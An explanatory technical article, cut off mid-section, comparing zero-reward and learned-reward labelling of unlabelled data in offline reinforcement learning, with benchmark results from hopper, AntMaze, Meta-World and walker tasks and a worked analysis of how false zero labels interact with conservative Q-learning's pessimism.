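# Zero-reward labels versus learned-reward labels for unlabelled data in offline reinforcement learning

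## What does it mean to label unlabelled data in offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions from numerical scores called rewards. Usually the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a good way of acting only from a fixed set of recordings that people or other controllers produced earlier. Researchers use it where live trials are too expensive or could do damage, as in robotics and health care.

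Standard offline reinforcement learning methods need a reward for every recorded step. Large datasets seldom have these rewards, especially when they were collected for another purpose. One way to label the data is to train a second model to predict the missing rewards. A much cruder way is to set every missing reward to zero. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reported in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the zeros often matched or beat the predictions, which is surprising because some of the zeros are wrong. Researchers still dispute how far this finding extends across datasets and algorithms.

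Suppose a robot arm has to learn to open a drawer. Its owners have recordings of a few dozen attempts, and someone has marked the step at which the drawer opened. They also have months of older recordings of the same arm lifting cups, closing doors and pushing blocks, which nobody has scored for drawer-opening. These recordings still show how the arm moves and how objects respond to it, and in some of them the gripper may have pulled the drawer open by accident. To use the older recordings, the owners must assign a reward to every step.

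### States, rewards and values

A recording consists of transitions. Each transition contains the state $s$ (for the arm, its joint angles and camera images), the action $a$ (a motor command), the next state $s'$ and, if somebody supplied one, the reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset.

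The aim is a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

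In the drawer task the reward is 1 on the step that opens the drawer and 0 on every other step. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action that leads to an open drawer ten steps later has a Q-value of about 0.90. If the drawer opens only after a hundred steps, the value is about 0.37.

Nobody computes these sums directly. Most algorithms train a neural network so that each Q-value agrees with the values one step further on. For every transition in the data they move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

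$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

and repeat until the values settle. The reward label enters the calculation only here, as $r$. If the owners of the arm write $r=0$ on an old transition, its target becomes $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and this can be well above zero when $s'$ is a good place to be. A zero label therefore does not mark the action as worthless. It only says that nothing was earned on that particular step.

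### Why offline algorithms need pessimism

The maximum in the target runs over all actions $a'$, including ones that nobody ever took in state $s'$. Suppose the recordings near the drawer handle contain only a slow pull and a gentle push. The network also returns a value for a violent sideways jerk, and because no data constrains that value, it could be 3, even though no return in this task can exceed 1. The maximum then selects the 3, later updates pass it back to earlier states, and the finished policy jerks the arm sideways. A robot that learned online would try the jerk, get no reward and correct the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failure of ordinary algorithms on fixed datasets to this mechanism, in which training steers the policy towards the actions with the most inflated values and the robot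 never tries those actions to correct the errors.

Offline algorithms counter it with some form of pessimism, a rule that lowers the value of actions with poor support in the data, or avoids such actions altogether. Two algorithms matter for the comparison of labels. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues proposed in that paper, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

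The last term is the ordinary fit to the target. The bracket after $\alpha$ adds the pessimism. Its first part is a soft version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions have the highest values. Its second part pushes up the values of actions that the behaviour policy $\hat\pi_\beta$ took. If the only two actions are the recorded pull, valued at 0.5, and the untried jerk, valued at 3, about 92% of the downward push falls on the jerk, while all of the upward push goes to the pull. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with $\alpha$ large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy in a state does not exceed its true value, though single Q-values may still be too high. Estimates can also be too low, and Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, modify conservative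 training with targets that span several steps to reduce this error.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, takes another route and never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It fits a second function, $V(s)$, to the Q-values of the recorded actions in each state, and it does so lopsidedly. A setting $\tau$ above one half makes the fit weigh Q-values above $V(s)$ more heavily than those below, so $V(s)$ settles near the best recorded action instead of the average one. Take a state where the data contain a push worth 0 and a pull worth 1 equally often. An ordinary fit gives 0.5; with $\tau=0.9$ the result is 0.9. The target for Q is then $r+\gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over untried actions. Once the values have settled, IQL extracts a policy by weighted imitation, choosing the $\pi$ that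 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

The action's advantage is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. At $\beta=0$, the policy copies the data as they are. At $\beta=3$, the pull gets about twenty times the weight of the push.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates values for actions that aren't in the dataset and lowers them, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating those actions and imitates the better recorded ones. For both algorithms, the dataset supplies the experience and determines which actions count as familiar. Adding unlabelled data changes both the experience and the set of familiar actions, and the two algorithms respond differently when the added steps are labelled with zero reward.

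### Four ways to treat the old recordings

The labelled data $\mathcal D_L$ consist of transitions $(s,a,s',r)$, where $r$ is the true reward of the target task. The unlabelled data $\mathcal D_U$ consist of transitions $(s,a,s')$ without that reward, though they may have rewards for a different task. For example, the cup-lifting recordings may include rewards for cup-lifting, but they are still unlabelled for the drawer task.

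Pooling the two sets makes sense only if actions have the same effects in both. In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) specify that the tasks share their states, their actions and the probabilities of what follows an action, and differ only in the reward. They test, for example, a simulated walker that has to run forward, run backward or jump. A stride forward provides the same information about how the walker's legs move in all three tasks, but it should get a different reward in each.

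The owners of the arm now have four options.

*No sharing* trains on $\mathcal D_L$ alone. It involves no false rewards and wastes everything in the old recordings.

*Zero labelling* gives each unlabelled transition the lowest reward that the task allows, rescaled so that this lowest value is zero. A task that charges −1 per step until success and 0 afterwards fits the rule once a 1 has gone on top of every reward. Yu and colleagues, who named the method unlabeled data sharing, or UDS, in 2022, write the training set as

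$$\mathcal D^{\text{eff}}=\mathcal D_L\cup\{(s,a,s',0):(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D_U\}$$

The labelled transitions keep their true rewards.

*Learned-reward labelling* fits a model $f_\theta(s,a)$ to the labelled data and writes its predictions on the rest. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the plain form, a regression over the $N_0$ labelled transitions:

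$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\big(f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-r_i\big)^2+\frac{\nu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes differences from the known rewards, and the second penalizes extreme parameters with strength $\nu$. If the reward is binary, a classifier can replace the regression.

*Oracle labelling*, which the papers call "Sharing All", gives every shared transition its true reward. It is possible only in experiments where the researchers have the reward function and hide it from the other methods. They use it as a baseline for those methods, but it isn't an upper bound on performance. In their 2021 walker tests, Yu and colleagues found that pooling data with correct rewards sometimes lowered the return, because a large amount of mediocre data changed what the pessimistic algorithm treated as familiar.

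Two steps from the old recordings show how the options differ. The predictions in the table are invented.

| Option | Step on which the arm lifts a cup | Step on which the drawer opens by accident |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | left out | left out |
| Zero labelling | 0 (correct) | 0 (false) |
| Learned-reward labelling | a prediction, say 0.2 | a prediction, say 0.6 |
| Oracle labelling | 0 | 1 |

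Zero labelling can only underestimate rewards, because zero is the minimum reward. A learned reward model can also overestimate them. If the algorithm favours actions with high estimated values, overestimating the reward for the cup step may do more harm than underestimating it for the drawer step.

### Why the true rewards are missing

In a simulator, the reward is a few lines of code that read the state. Anyone who has the code can run it over old data and get correct labels for a new task with little effort, and the 2021 sharing method assumed that labels could be obtained this way. A physical robot has no such code. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) notes that task rewards do not occur naturally in real-world robotics, so somebody has to watch the video and judge. The paper's dataset held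 more than 400 hours of robot recordings from several cameras, and somebody would have to review them again for every new task.

Hand labels also don't extend to new data, because a person who scores a thousand steps produces a thousand numbers but no function that can score other steps. For this reason, Yu and colleagues call access to the reward in functional form a strong assumption, and their 2022 paper drops it.

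### Learned rewards and constant rewards before 2022

Cabi and colleagues labelled their data with a learned reward. Annotators watched a selection of episodes and drew a curve under each video to show the robot's progress on the task, which let them score hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers trained a neural network to rank frames in the same order, used it to label all their recordings, including those made for other tasks, and then trained policies offline on the result. The policies learned to lift and stack objects of varied shapes. Early versions, though, often exploited high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour, which the researchers call "delusions". The researchers corrected these by annotating the offending episodes and retraining, typically two or three times per task. This correction requires running the policy on a robot and seeing it misbehave, which a strictly offline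 setting rules out.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) asked how few annotations such a pipeline needs. They used a simulated arm on four tasks, with about 8,000 episodes for each. When they trained a reward model on step-by-step labels from only 16 to 47 successful episodes, the resulting policies were unreliable and sometimes no better than plain imitation of those episodes. They then added the unlabelled episodes to the reward model's training set with every step labelled zero, even though some of those labels were false. Policies trained with the new reward model performed nearly as well as those trained on true rewards.

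The same paper contains an early hint that the choice of algorithm matters. An algorithm that imitates recorded actions in proportion to their estimated value, much like the last step of IQL, still performed well on all four tasks when trained with one of the learned reward models. D4PG, which has no imitation step, learned almost nothing with the same reward model, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with true rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that imitation protects a policy from errors in the reward, but they present this as an intuition that needs further study.

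Constant rewards originated separately in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert and the data contain no rewards. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gave every step of the expert's demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own experience a reward of 0, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the mixture. It did better than direct imitation and about as well as a more elaborate method with a learned reward. The learner kept adding experience because the setting was online. As it improved, more of its steps resembled the expert's but still received 0, which lowered the average reward for good behaviour. Reddy and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the demonstrations, which kept the average for an expert-like step from falling below one half. They saw no loss of performance from the lower average as long as training stopped once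 the error had levelled off.

The recipe gave mixed results on fixed datasets. Konyushkova and colleagues used it as a baseline, giving a reward of 1 to every step of the demonstrations and 0 to every other step. It worked well for putting an object in a box but did worse than plain imitation for sliding and inserting. Their version is cruder than zero labelling because it also overwrites the rewards in the demonstrations, so even the first second, before the arm has touched anything, counts as a success.

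The closest forerunner is *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which used a robot much like the one with the drawer. The robot had learned to take an object out of an open drawer and then faced a closed one. The task data contained no drawer-opening, while the prior data contained drawer-opening but no removal of the new object. *COG* labels every prior transition with reward 0, pools the two datasets and runs CQL. The reward of 1 for removing the object first raises the value of holding it, then of reaching for it, then of standing before an open drawer. The prior recordings of drawer-opening end in that last state, so training then passes value back along them to the closed drawer. The policy can therefore open the drawer and remove the object, even though no recording shows the whole sequence. In the hardest test, the robot chained four skills: picking, placing, drawer opening and grasping.

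The zero-reward labels in COG were all correct, because the prior data never solved the new task. Yu and colleagues distinguish their 2022 work from COG on this point. They also labelled data with zero reward, but some steps in their data, or nearly all, had a true reward above zero.

### The test domains

The accuracy of zero-reward labels depends on whether the reward is sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only on success, so a zero is correct for most steps of most recordings. A dense reward, such as one for forward speed, gives a varying amount at nearly every step, so a label set to the task's minimum reward is wrong almost everywhere. The experiments on zero and learned labels cover both kinds of reward.

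Hopper and walker2d are dense-reward tasks in which a simulated body, with one leg in hopper and two in walker2d, should run as fast as possible without falling. Their standard datasets come from *D4RL* (2020), a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a hopper state consists of 11 numbers and an action of 3, while a walker2d state consists of 17 and an action of 6. The datasets are named after the policy that produced them: "random" data come from an untrained policy, "expert" data from a fully trained one, and "medium" data from one with about a third of the expert's performance (*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Each dataset holds about a million transitions. Yu and colleagues also use the walker for their three tasks of running forward,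 running backward and jumping.

AntMaze, which *D4RL* introduced, puts a four-legged body in a maze with a goal. The reward is sparse. Each state is 29 numbers and each action is 8. "Medium" and "large" refer to the size of the maze, so "medium" means something different here than in hopper. A good policy has to join pieces of several recordings, and there may be no single recording that leads from the start to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues single out these tasks as the ones where IQL clearly improved on earlier methods. *D4RL* is old for the field but still used, and *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on its hopper, walker2d and AntMaze files.

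Meta-World is a family of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The label experiments use four of them: opening a door, closing a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the data for each task can include recordings from the other three. When a recording of the arm closing a door is used for the drawer-opening task, its true rewards are mostly zero, so labelling them zero is mostly correct.

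## Did zero labels beat learned rewards in the original experiments?

On average, zero labels beat learned rewards. Yu and colleagues compared the two on several of these domains, and zero labels scored 11 points higher in one hopper test and more than 80 points higher in one of the mazes. However, zero labels did much worse than learned rewards on one Meta-World task, and in a separate test on the simulated walker they did worse than leaving the unlabelled data out.

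### The competing methods

Every method in the comparison used CQL, so the runs within a test differ mainly in which transitions they train on and what rewards those transitions are assigned. The main alternative to zero labelling was a supervised reward predictor, the plain form of learned-reward labelling.

Two more competing methods learn from examples of success instead of numerical rewards. VICE (variational inverse control with events) trains a classifier to distinguish states in which the task has succeeded from other states, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. For the robot arm, the examples would be camera images of an open drawer. RCE (recursive classification of examples) uses no reward. Its classifier estimates how likely success is at some later point, given the present state and action, and this estimate replaces the Q-value.

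On average, neither VICE nor RCE performed as well as zero labelling. Both methods come from online learning, where the learner keeps collecting fresh counterexamples. If the classifier wrongly accepts a half-open drawer, the robot soon produces many half-open drawers and the classifier can learn to reject them, but a fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction. The supervised predictor is the more important comparison, since most people with a partly labelled dataset would try it first.

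The tests use different units. Hopper scores follow the *D4RL* scale, on which 0 is the return of an untrained policy and 100 that of an expert. AntMaze scores are the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. Results for Meta-World and the image-based tasks are success rates, and those for the walker are raw returns. Each figure is a mean over several training runs with different random seeds, and most come with a 95% confidence interval.

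Some of the baseline results are older than the method they are compared with. The no-sharing and oracle figures for Meta-World, the walker and the image-based tasks match those Yu and colleagues published in 2021. They come from six seeds for Meta-World and the walker, and three for the image-based tasks.

| Test | Zero labelling | Reward predictor | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert labelled data and random unlabelled data | 78.6 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
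| AntMaze, medium maze, single task | 82.7 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Meta-World, mean of four tasks | 56.4% | 41.0% | 33.4% |
| Image-based manipulation, mean of ten tasks | 67.3% | no run | 60.8% |

### Hopper and AntMaze

In the hopper test, the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data from an untrained policy. The unlabelled data therefore shows the one-legged hopper twitching and falling over, which offers little to a learner that already has expert examples. Zero labelling scored 78.6 and no sharing scored 77.1, so the extra data made almost no difference.

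The test does measure how much harm the labels do. The reward is dense, so the zeros were wrong on most steps, yet the score did not drop. With the predictor's labels on the same transitions, the score fell to 67.6. Someone with only these two datasets would have lost almost ten points by training a reward model and could have avoided the loss by discarding the random data.

In the medium maze, by contrast, the unlabelled data helped a great deal. A policy trained on the labelled data alone reached the goal in 17.2% of attempts, and adding the unlabelled data with zero labels raised this to 82.7%. With the predictor's labels on the same unlabelled data, the ant never reached the goal. The unlabelled data can help because the labelled data show where the reward is and the unlabelled recordings add routes through the rest of the maze. Training can then pass value back along those routes, just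 as *COG* passed it back to the closed drawer.

The 65-point gain in the single-task test is the strongest result in favour of zero labelling, but the maze alone doesn't guarantee a gain of that size. In 2021, Yu and colleagues had used the medium maze with three different goals and divided the recordings among the goals at random. No sharing reached 21.6% and sharing with true rewards reached 22.9%, so even perfect labels on the extra data added only about one point. The gain in the single-task test must therefore depend heavily on how that test divided the recordings into labelled and unlabelled ones.

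### Doors and drawers

For the four Meta-World tasks, the researchers put the door and the drawer on one table so that recordings from every task would have the same kind of state. Door opening and drawer closing each had about 152,000 transitions of "medium-replay" data, meaning everything a policy recorded while it was still learning online. Door closing and drawer opening each had only about 2,000 transitions, from ten expert attempts.

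The labelled data alone were enough for only one of the four tasks. In the 2021 runs by Yu and colleagues, training without data sharing gave success rates of 99.0% for closing the drawer, 16.0% for opening the drawer, 14.5% for opening the door and 4.0% for closing the door, a mean of 33.4%. Sharing all the data with true rewards raised the mean to 59.4%.

Zero labelling averaged 56.4%, and the learned reward predictor averaged 41.0%. Zero labelling gained 23 of the 26 percentage points that true rewards would have added over no sharing, without any reward labels on the shared data. The predictor's average is inside the 95% interval for no sharing, about 25% to 42%, so the runs do not establish that the learned labels helped.

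Zero labelling's 15-point lead over the predictor is also less certain than it looks, because the intervals around the two means overlap. The overlap doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, but it means that a few more training runs could change the size of the lead considerably.

The door-closing task shows why the intervals are so wide. The predictor succeeded in 99.3% of attempts and zero labelling in 12.3%, which goes against the paper's main finding. True rewards on the same shared data gave only 48.3%, plus or minus 27 points, and label accuracy can't explain how a learned reward beats the true one by about 50 points. Perhaps the predictor's output rose gradually as the door swung shut, giving the policy partial credit, whereas the true reward stays at 0 until the door is closed. This is a guess that can't be checked without the predictions themselves.

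If the four tasks count equally, as they do in the 2021 averages, the three tasks other than door closing average about 71% for zero labelling, about 22% for the predictor and 43% for no sharing. The learned labels did substantial harm on drawer closing. The predictor's rates on the three tasks add up to about 65 points, so it closed the drawer in at most 65% of attempts, compared with 99% for the labelled data alone.

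Zero labelling's lead came from the two opening tasks. Even if it closed the drawer every time, it must have averaged at least 56% on opening the door and the drawer, compared with about 15% for no sharing and at most 32% for the reward predictor. The overall averages of 56.4% for zero labelling and 41.0% for the predictor therefore combine a very large win for the predictor on one task with large wins for zero labelling on the other three.

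### Lifting and placing from camera images

The image-based tests come closest to the robot arm with its months of old recordings. A simulated arm uses camera images to perform ten tasks. Seven involve lifting a particular object, such as a banana or a milk box, and three involve placing an object in a bowl, on a plate or on a divided plate. The researchers trained a separate policy online for each task until it succeeded about 40% of the time at lifting or 80% at placing, and they kept everything the arm did during that training. This gave 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each.

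The 2021 image runs used a close relative of CQL. The algorithm picks untried actions with high estimated values and trains those values towards 0, the lowest possible return when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This makes it pessimistic in the same way as CQL, but it omits the part of CQL's penalty that pushes up the values of recorded actions.

Zero labelling averaged 67.3% over the ten tasks, compared with 66.4% for true rewards and 60.8% for no sharing. On average, then, the false zeros did not measurably reduce performance. The gain over no sharing is modest, however, and with three seeds the interval for no sharing extends up to 68.3%, which includes the zero-labelling average.

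The runs with true rewards may explain why the average changes so little. In 2021, Yu and colleagues found that sharing data raised average success on the lifting tasks from 51% to 62% but lowered it on the placing tasks from 84% to 76%. The placing policies already worked well when trained on their own data and had little to gain from thousands of recordings of half-successful lifting.

The original experiments did not test a reward predictor on the image tasks, so those results show that zeros are a usable label for camera data, but not that they beat learned rewards there. This is the most serious gap in the comparison because reward models for real robots usually have to work from images, as the one from Cabi and colleagues did.

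### The walker test

Each of the three walker tasks has a dense reward. For running forward, the reward is the forward speed $v_x$ minus a small charge for effort:

$$r=v_x-0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

For jumping, the walker earns points for height $z$ above its starting height $z_0$ and loses them for moving sideways:

$$r=-\lvert v_x\rvert-0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2+10\,(z-z_0)$$

Standing still earns about 0 under the first formula, and running backward earns less, so a label of zero would be too high for a backward step. Because the label must be the task's minimum reward, the experiment used the lowest reward in the dataset for every shared transition.

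Zero labelling averaged 796.7 over the three tasks, and no sharing averaged 926.6. The gap is about 130 points, while the interval for no sharing is only 38 points either way. Yu and colleagues write in their appendix that zero labelling improves on no sharing in this test, but their figures show the opposite.

It would be easy to blame the labels, which were wrong on nearly every shared step. The runs with true rewards point to another cause:

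| Walker task | The task's own data | No sharing | Oracle labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run forward | 109,900 transitions, medium-replay | 590.1 | 701.4 |
| Run backward | 31,298 transitions, medium | 614.7 | 756.7 |
| Jump | 5,000 transitions, expert | 1575.2 | 885.1 |
| Average | | 926.6 | 781.0 |

Even with every label correct, sharing data lowered the average to 781.0, slightly below the result with false labels. The two running tasks improved, but the jumping score fell by almost 700 points. Sharing added 28 times as many transitions of mediocre running to the jumping task's 5,000 expert transitions, so CQL's training data now included running actions in states where an expert would jump.

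A perfect reward model would have produced the oracle labels, so it would also have done worse than not sharing the data. The walker test therefore doesn't support learned rewards. It does show that adding zero-labelled data can be worse than leaving that data out, and that someone with a small, excellent labelled dataset should be wary of adding a large, mediocre one, however it is labelled. Yu and colleagues also tested CDS+UDS, which weights the shared transitions to limit this harm.

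### How strong were the learned labels?

In the medium maze, the policy trained on the predictor's labels scored exactly 0.0. The reward in AntMaze is 1 when the ant reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. A predictor that had learned nothing and output 0 for every step would have produced the same labels as zero labelling, and the resulting policy would have scored about 82.7. Unless the training runs failed for some unrelated reason, the predictor must therefore have given the unlabelled steps values that led the policy away from the goal.

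Very small values are enough for this. Suppose the predictor returns 0.01 instead of 0 on ordinary steps in the maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ant that wanders forever collects

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^{t}\times 0.01=\frac{0.01}{1-0.99}=1$$

which equals the reward for reaching the goal. The episode ends at the goal, so arriving there also stops the trickle of false reward. At 0.01 per step the ant has no reason to prefer the goal to wandering, and at 0.02 it has a reason to stay away. Meanwhile an error of 0.01 on every step adds only 0.0001 to the predictor's mean squared error, where nobody would notice it.

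It is unknown whether this happened in the experiment, but the possibility suggests that a better-built predictor might have scored far above zero. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, rounding each prediction to the nearer value would remove every error of this size. Konyushkova and colleagues had also used a stronger method, adding zero-labelled episodes to their reward model's training set, whereas the supervised predictor in the 2022 tests learned from the labelled data alone.

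The appendix in which Yu and colleagues list the dataset sizes gives no training details for the learned labellers, so it is hard to judge how much effort went into them. Readers can't tell how large the networks were, when training stopped, or whether anyone checked the predictions before CQL used them. A 0.0 next to an 82.7 would normally prompt such a check, because a baseline that performs far worse than ignoring the unlabelled data often has an easily fixed fault.

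The same kind of reward predictor scored 67.6 on hopper and 99.3% on door closing, so it was not broken in general. The comparison is still fair, because a user who works strictly offline may well end up with a predictor like the one in the maze. Cabi and colleagues could try their policies on a robot, but this user sees a low prediction error, concludes that the model is fine, and discovers the problem only once the robot is in use. Zero labelling has no reward model to train or check, which is a practical advantage even if a more carefully built predictor could have beaten it.

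At the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, Yu and colleagues described zero rewards as a way to share data effectively "without learning any reward model at all". Their results support this for most of the tests, but clearly not for the walker. The further claim that zero rewards beat learned rewards holds on average in these simulated domains when labels are few, the policy is trained with CQL and the reward model is simple.

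## Why can a label known to be wrong still give a good policy?

A policy depends on how the values of actions compare. If false zeros lower every action's value by the same proportion, the best action stays the best, even though most of the labels are wrong. If the zeros fall mainly on the good actions, a worse action can appear better. Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about the trade-off between the error from false zeros and the benefit of the extra data. A calculation with only two actions shows most of what the theorem contains.

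### The effective reward

Suppose the pooled data hold many copies of the same state-action pair, and only some of them carry the true reward $r$. All the copies share one Q-value. Training pulls it towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ on the labelled copies and towards $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ on the others. Because training minimises the squared error, the Q-value settles at the average of the targets:

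$$f\,\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)+(1-f)\,\big(0+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)=f\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the labelled share, the fraction of all copies of the pair that carry a true reward. The immediate reward shrinks from $r$ to the effective reward $f\,r$, but the value of the next state is not multiplied by $f$.

In a simple example, an agent chooses once between action A, with a true reward of 1, and action B, with a true reward of 0.5. Nothing follows the choice, so each action's value is just its reward. The table compares two ways of pooling labelled and unlabelled copies of these actions.

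| Pool | Copies of A | Copies of B | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 labelled, 90 unlabelled | 10 labelled, 90 unlabelled | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lopsided | 10 labelled, 190 unlabelled | 10 labelled, none unlabelled | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The number of false labels is almost the same in both pools, 180 in the even one and 190 in the lopsided one. Yet A still looks twice as good as B in the even pool, while B looks ten times as good as A in the lopsided pool. The number of false labels is therefore a poor predictor of the resulting policy. A looks better than B as long as its labelled share is more than half of B's.

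### How pessimism changes the choice

An algorithm that simply took the action with the highest effective reward would choose correctly in the even pool and wrongly in the lopsided one. CQL is more cautious. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under its penalised Q-function is the solution of

$$\max_\pi\;\hat J(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)\big],\qquad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

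The first term, $\hat J(\pi)$, is the policy's return estimated from the data, including the false labels. $D$ is zero when the policy matches the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, and it grows when the policy favours actions that are rare in the data. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

If the labelled share is the same for every state-action pair, zero labelling multiplies every reward, and so every return, by $f$. The objective becomes

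$$f\,\hat J(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,D=f\,\Big[\hat J(\pi)-\frac{\alpha/f}{1-\gamma}\,D\Big]$$

where $\hat J$ now stands for the return with true rewards. The factor in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best. Zero labels with coefficient $\alpha$ therefore give the same policy as true labels with coefficient $\alpha/f$. With a labelled share of one tenth, the algorithm is ten times as pessimistic as its settings suggest.

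The even pool confirms this. With true labels and $\alpha=0.05$, the best policy always picks A. With zero labels and the same coefficient, it picks B with probability 0.375, as it does with true labels at $\alpha=0.5$. The zero labels still rank the actions correctly, but the policy's preference for A is too weak.

In the lopsided pool, B makes up 10 of 210 copies, so a policy that copies the data picks B about 5% of the time. The best probability of picking B is $\tfrac{1}{21}+0.0102/\alpha$, capped at 1. The next table adds the average true reward of the policy with this probability and of a policy trained on the 20 labelled copies alone.

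| Coefficient $\alpha$ | Probability of B, zero labels | True reward, zero labels | True reward, no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

With weak pessimism, the policy follows the false labels and always takes the worse action. Strong pessimism keeps the policy close to the data, where most actions are A, so the reversed rewards have little effect. At $\alpha=0.5$, zero labelling even beats no sharing, because whoever recorded the 190 unlabelled copies kept choosing A. The policy isn't learning from the rewards in that case. Simply copying the pooled data would earn 0.976, slightly more than any of the three zero-labelled policies.

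Zero-reward labels would be unnecessary in a problem this small, because the labelled copies already show both rewards. The example isolates the effect of the labels and leaves out the difficulty of predicting rewards for unfamiliar steps.

### The labelled share inside a training batch

The hopper tests had 10,000 labelled transitions and a million unlabelled ones, so just under 1% of the data was labelled. Yu and colleagues drew half of each batch of 256 transitions from the labelled data, so the algorithm never trained on that raw mixture. If it had, and the labelled share were 1% everywhere, pessimism would have been about a hundred times stronger than its setting. In their multi-task tests on low-dimensional states, each task got 128 transitions per batch, of which 64 were its own. Reddy and colleagues had taken the same precaution with their constant rewards.

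When half of every batch is labelled and both datasets have the same distribution, the effective share of labelled data is 0.5, and pessimism only doubles. This makes the success of zero labels in the experiments less surprising than it would seem from the raw counts of labelled and unlabelled data. Pooling the two datasets and sampling at random would be a different and much more pessimistic method.

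Balancing the batches also changes the behaviour policy that the algorithm sees. In the lopsided pool, half of each balanced batch would come from the 20 labelled copies. The effective reward of A would rise from 0.05 to 0.33, still below B's 0.5, and B would make up a quarter of the batch instead of a twenty-first. With $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy would then pick B with probability 0.28, up from 0.07. The policy would be worse even though the rewards are more accurate, because balancing dilutes the good unlabelled behaviour. When the labelled data is expert and the unlabelled data is poor, as is more common in the tests, balancing helps the policy both by making the rewards more accurate and by increasing the share of good behaviour in each batch.

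### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues had already proved that CQL, given correct rewards, is unlikely to end up much worse than the behaviour policy. Theorem 4.1 of Yu and colleagues extends this guarantee to data with false zeros. Let $\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy of the pooled data and $J$ the true return. With high probability,

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_\beta)\;-\;\text{reward bias}\;-\;\text{sampling error}\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$$

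The proof assumes a tabular setting, with finite sets of states and actions and a separate table entry for each state-action pair. Every pair must occur in the data, all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the observed rewards and transitions must approach their true averages as the number of copies grows. The algorithm must also solve a penalised problem like the one shown above.

None of the robot tasks is tabular, because their states are lists of real numbers. The same state-action pair hardly ever occurs twice, so the labelled share of a single pair is nearly always 0 or 1. A neural network instead averages over similar pairs, and which pairs count as similar depends on the network. Yu and colleagues note that the analysis could be extended to linear function approximation, where the data only need to cover every direction of the feature space. For deep networks, the theorem indicates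 which quantities matter but does not prove that the method works.

### Reward bias

The reward-bias term is the new part of the theorem:

$$\text{reward bias}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

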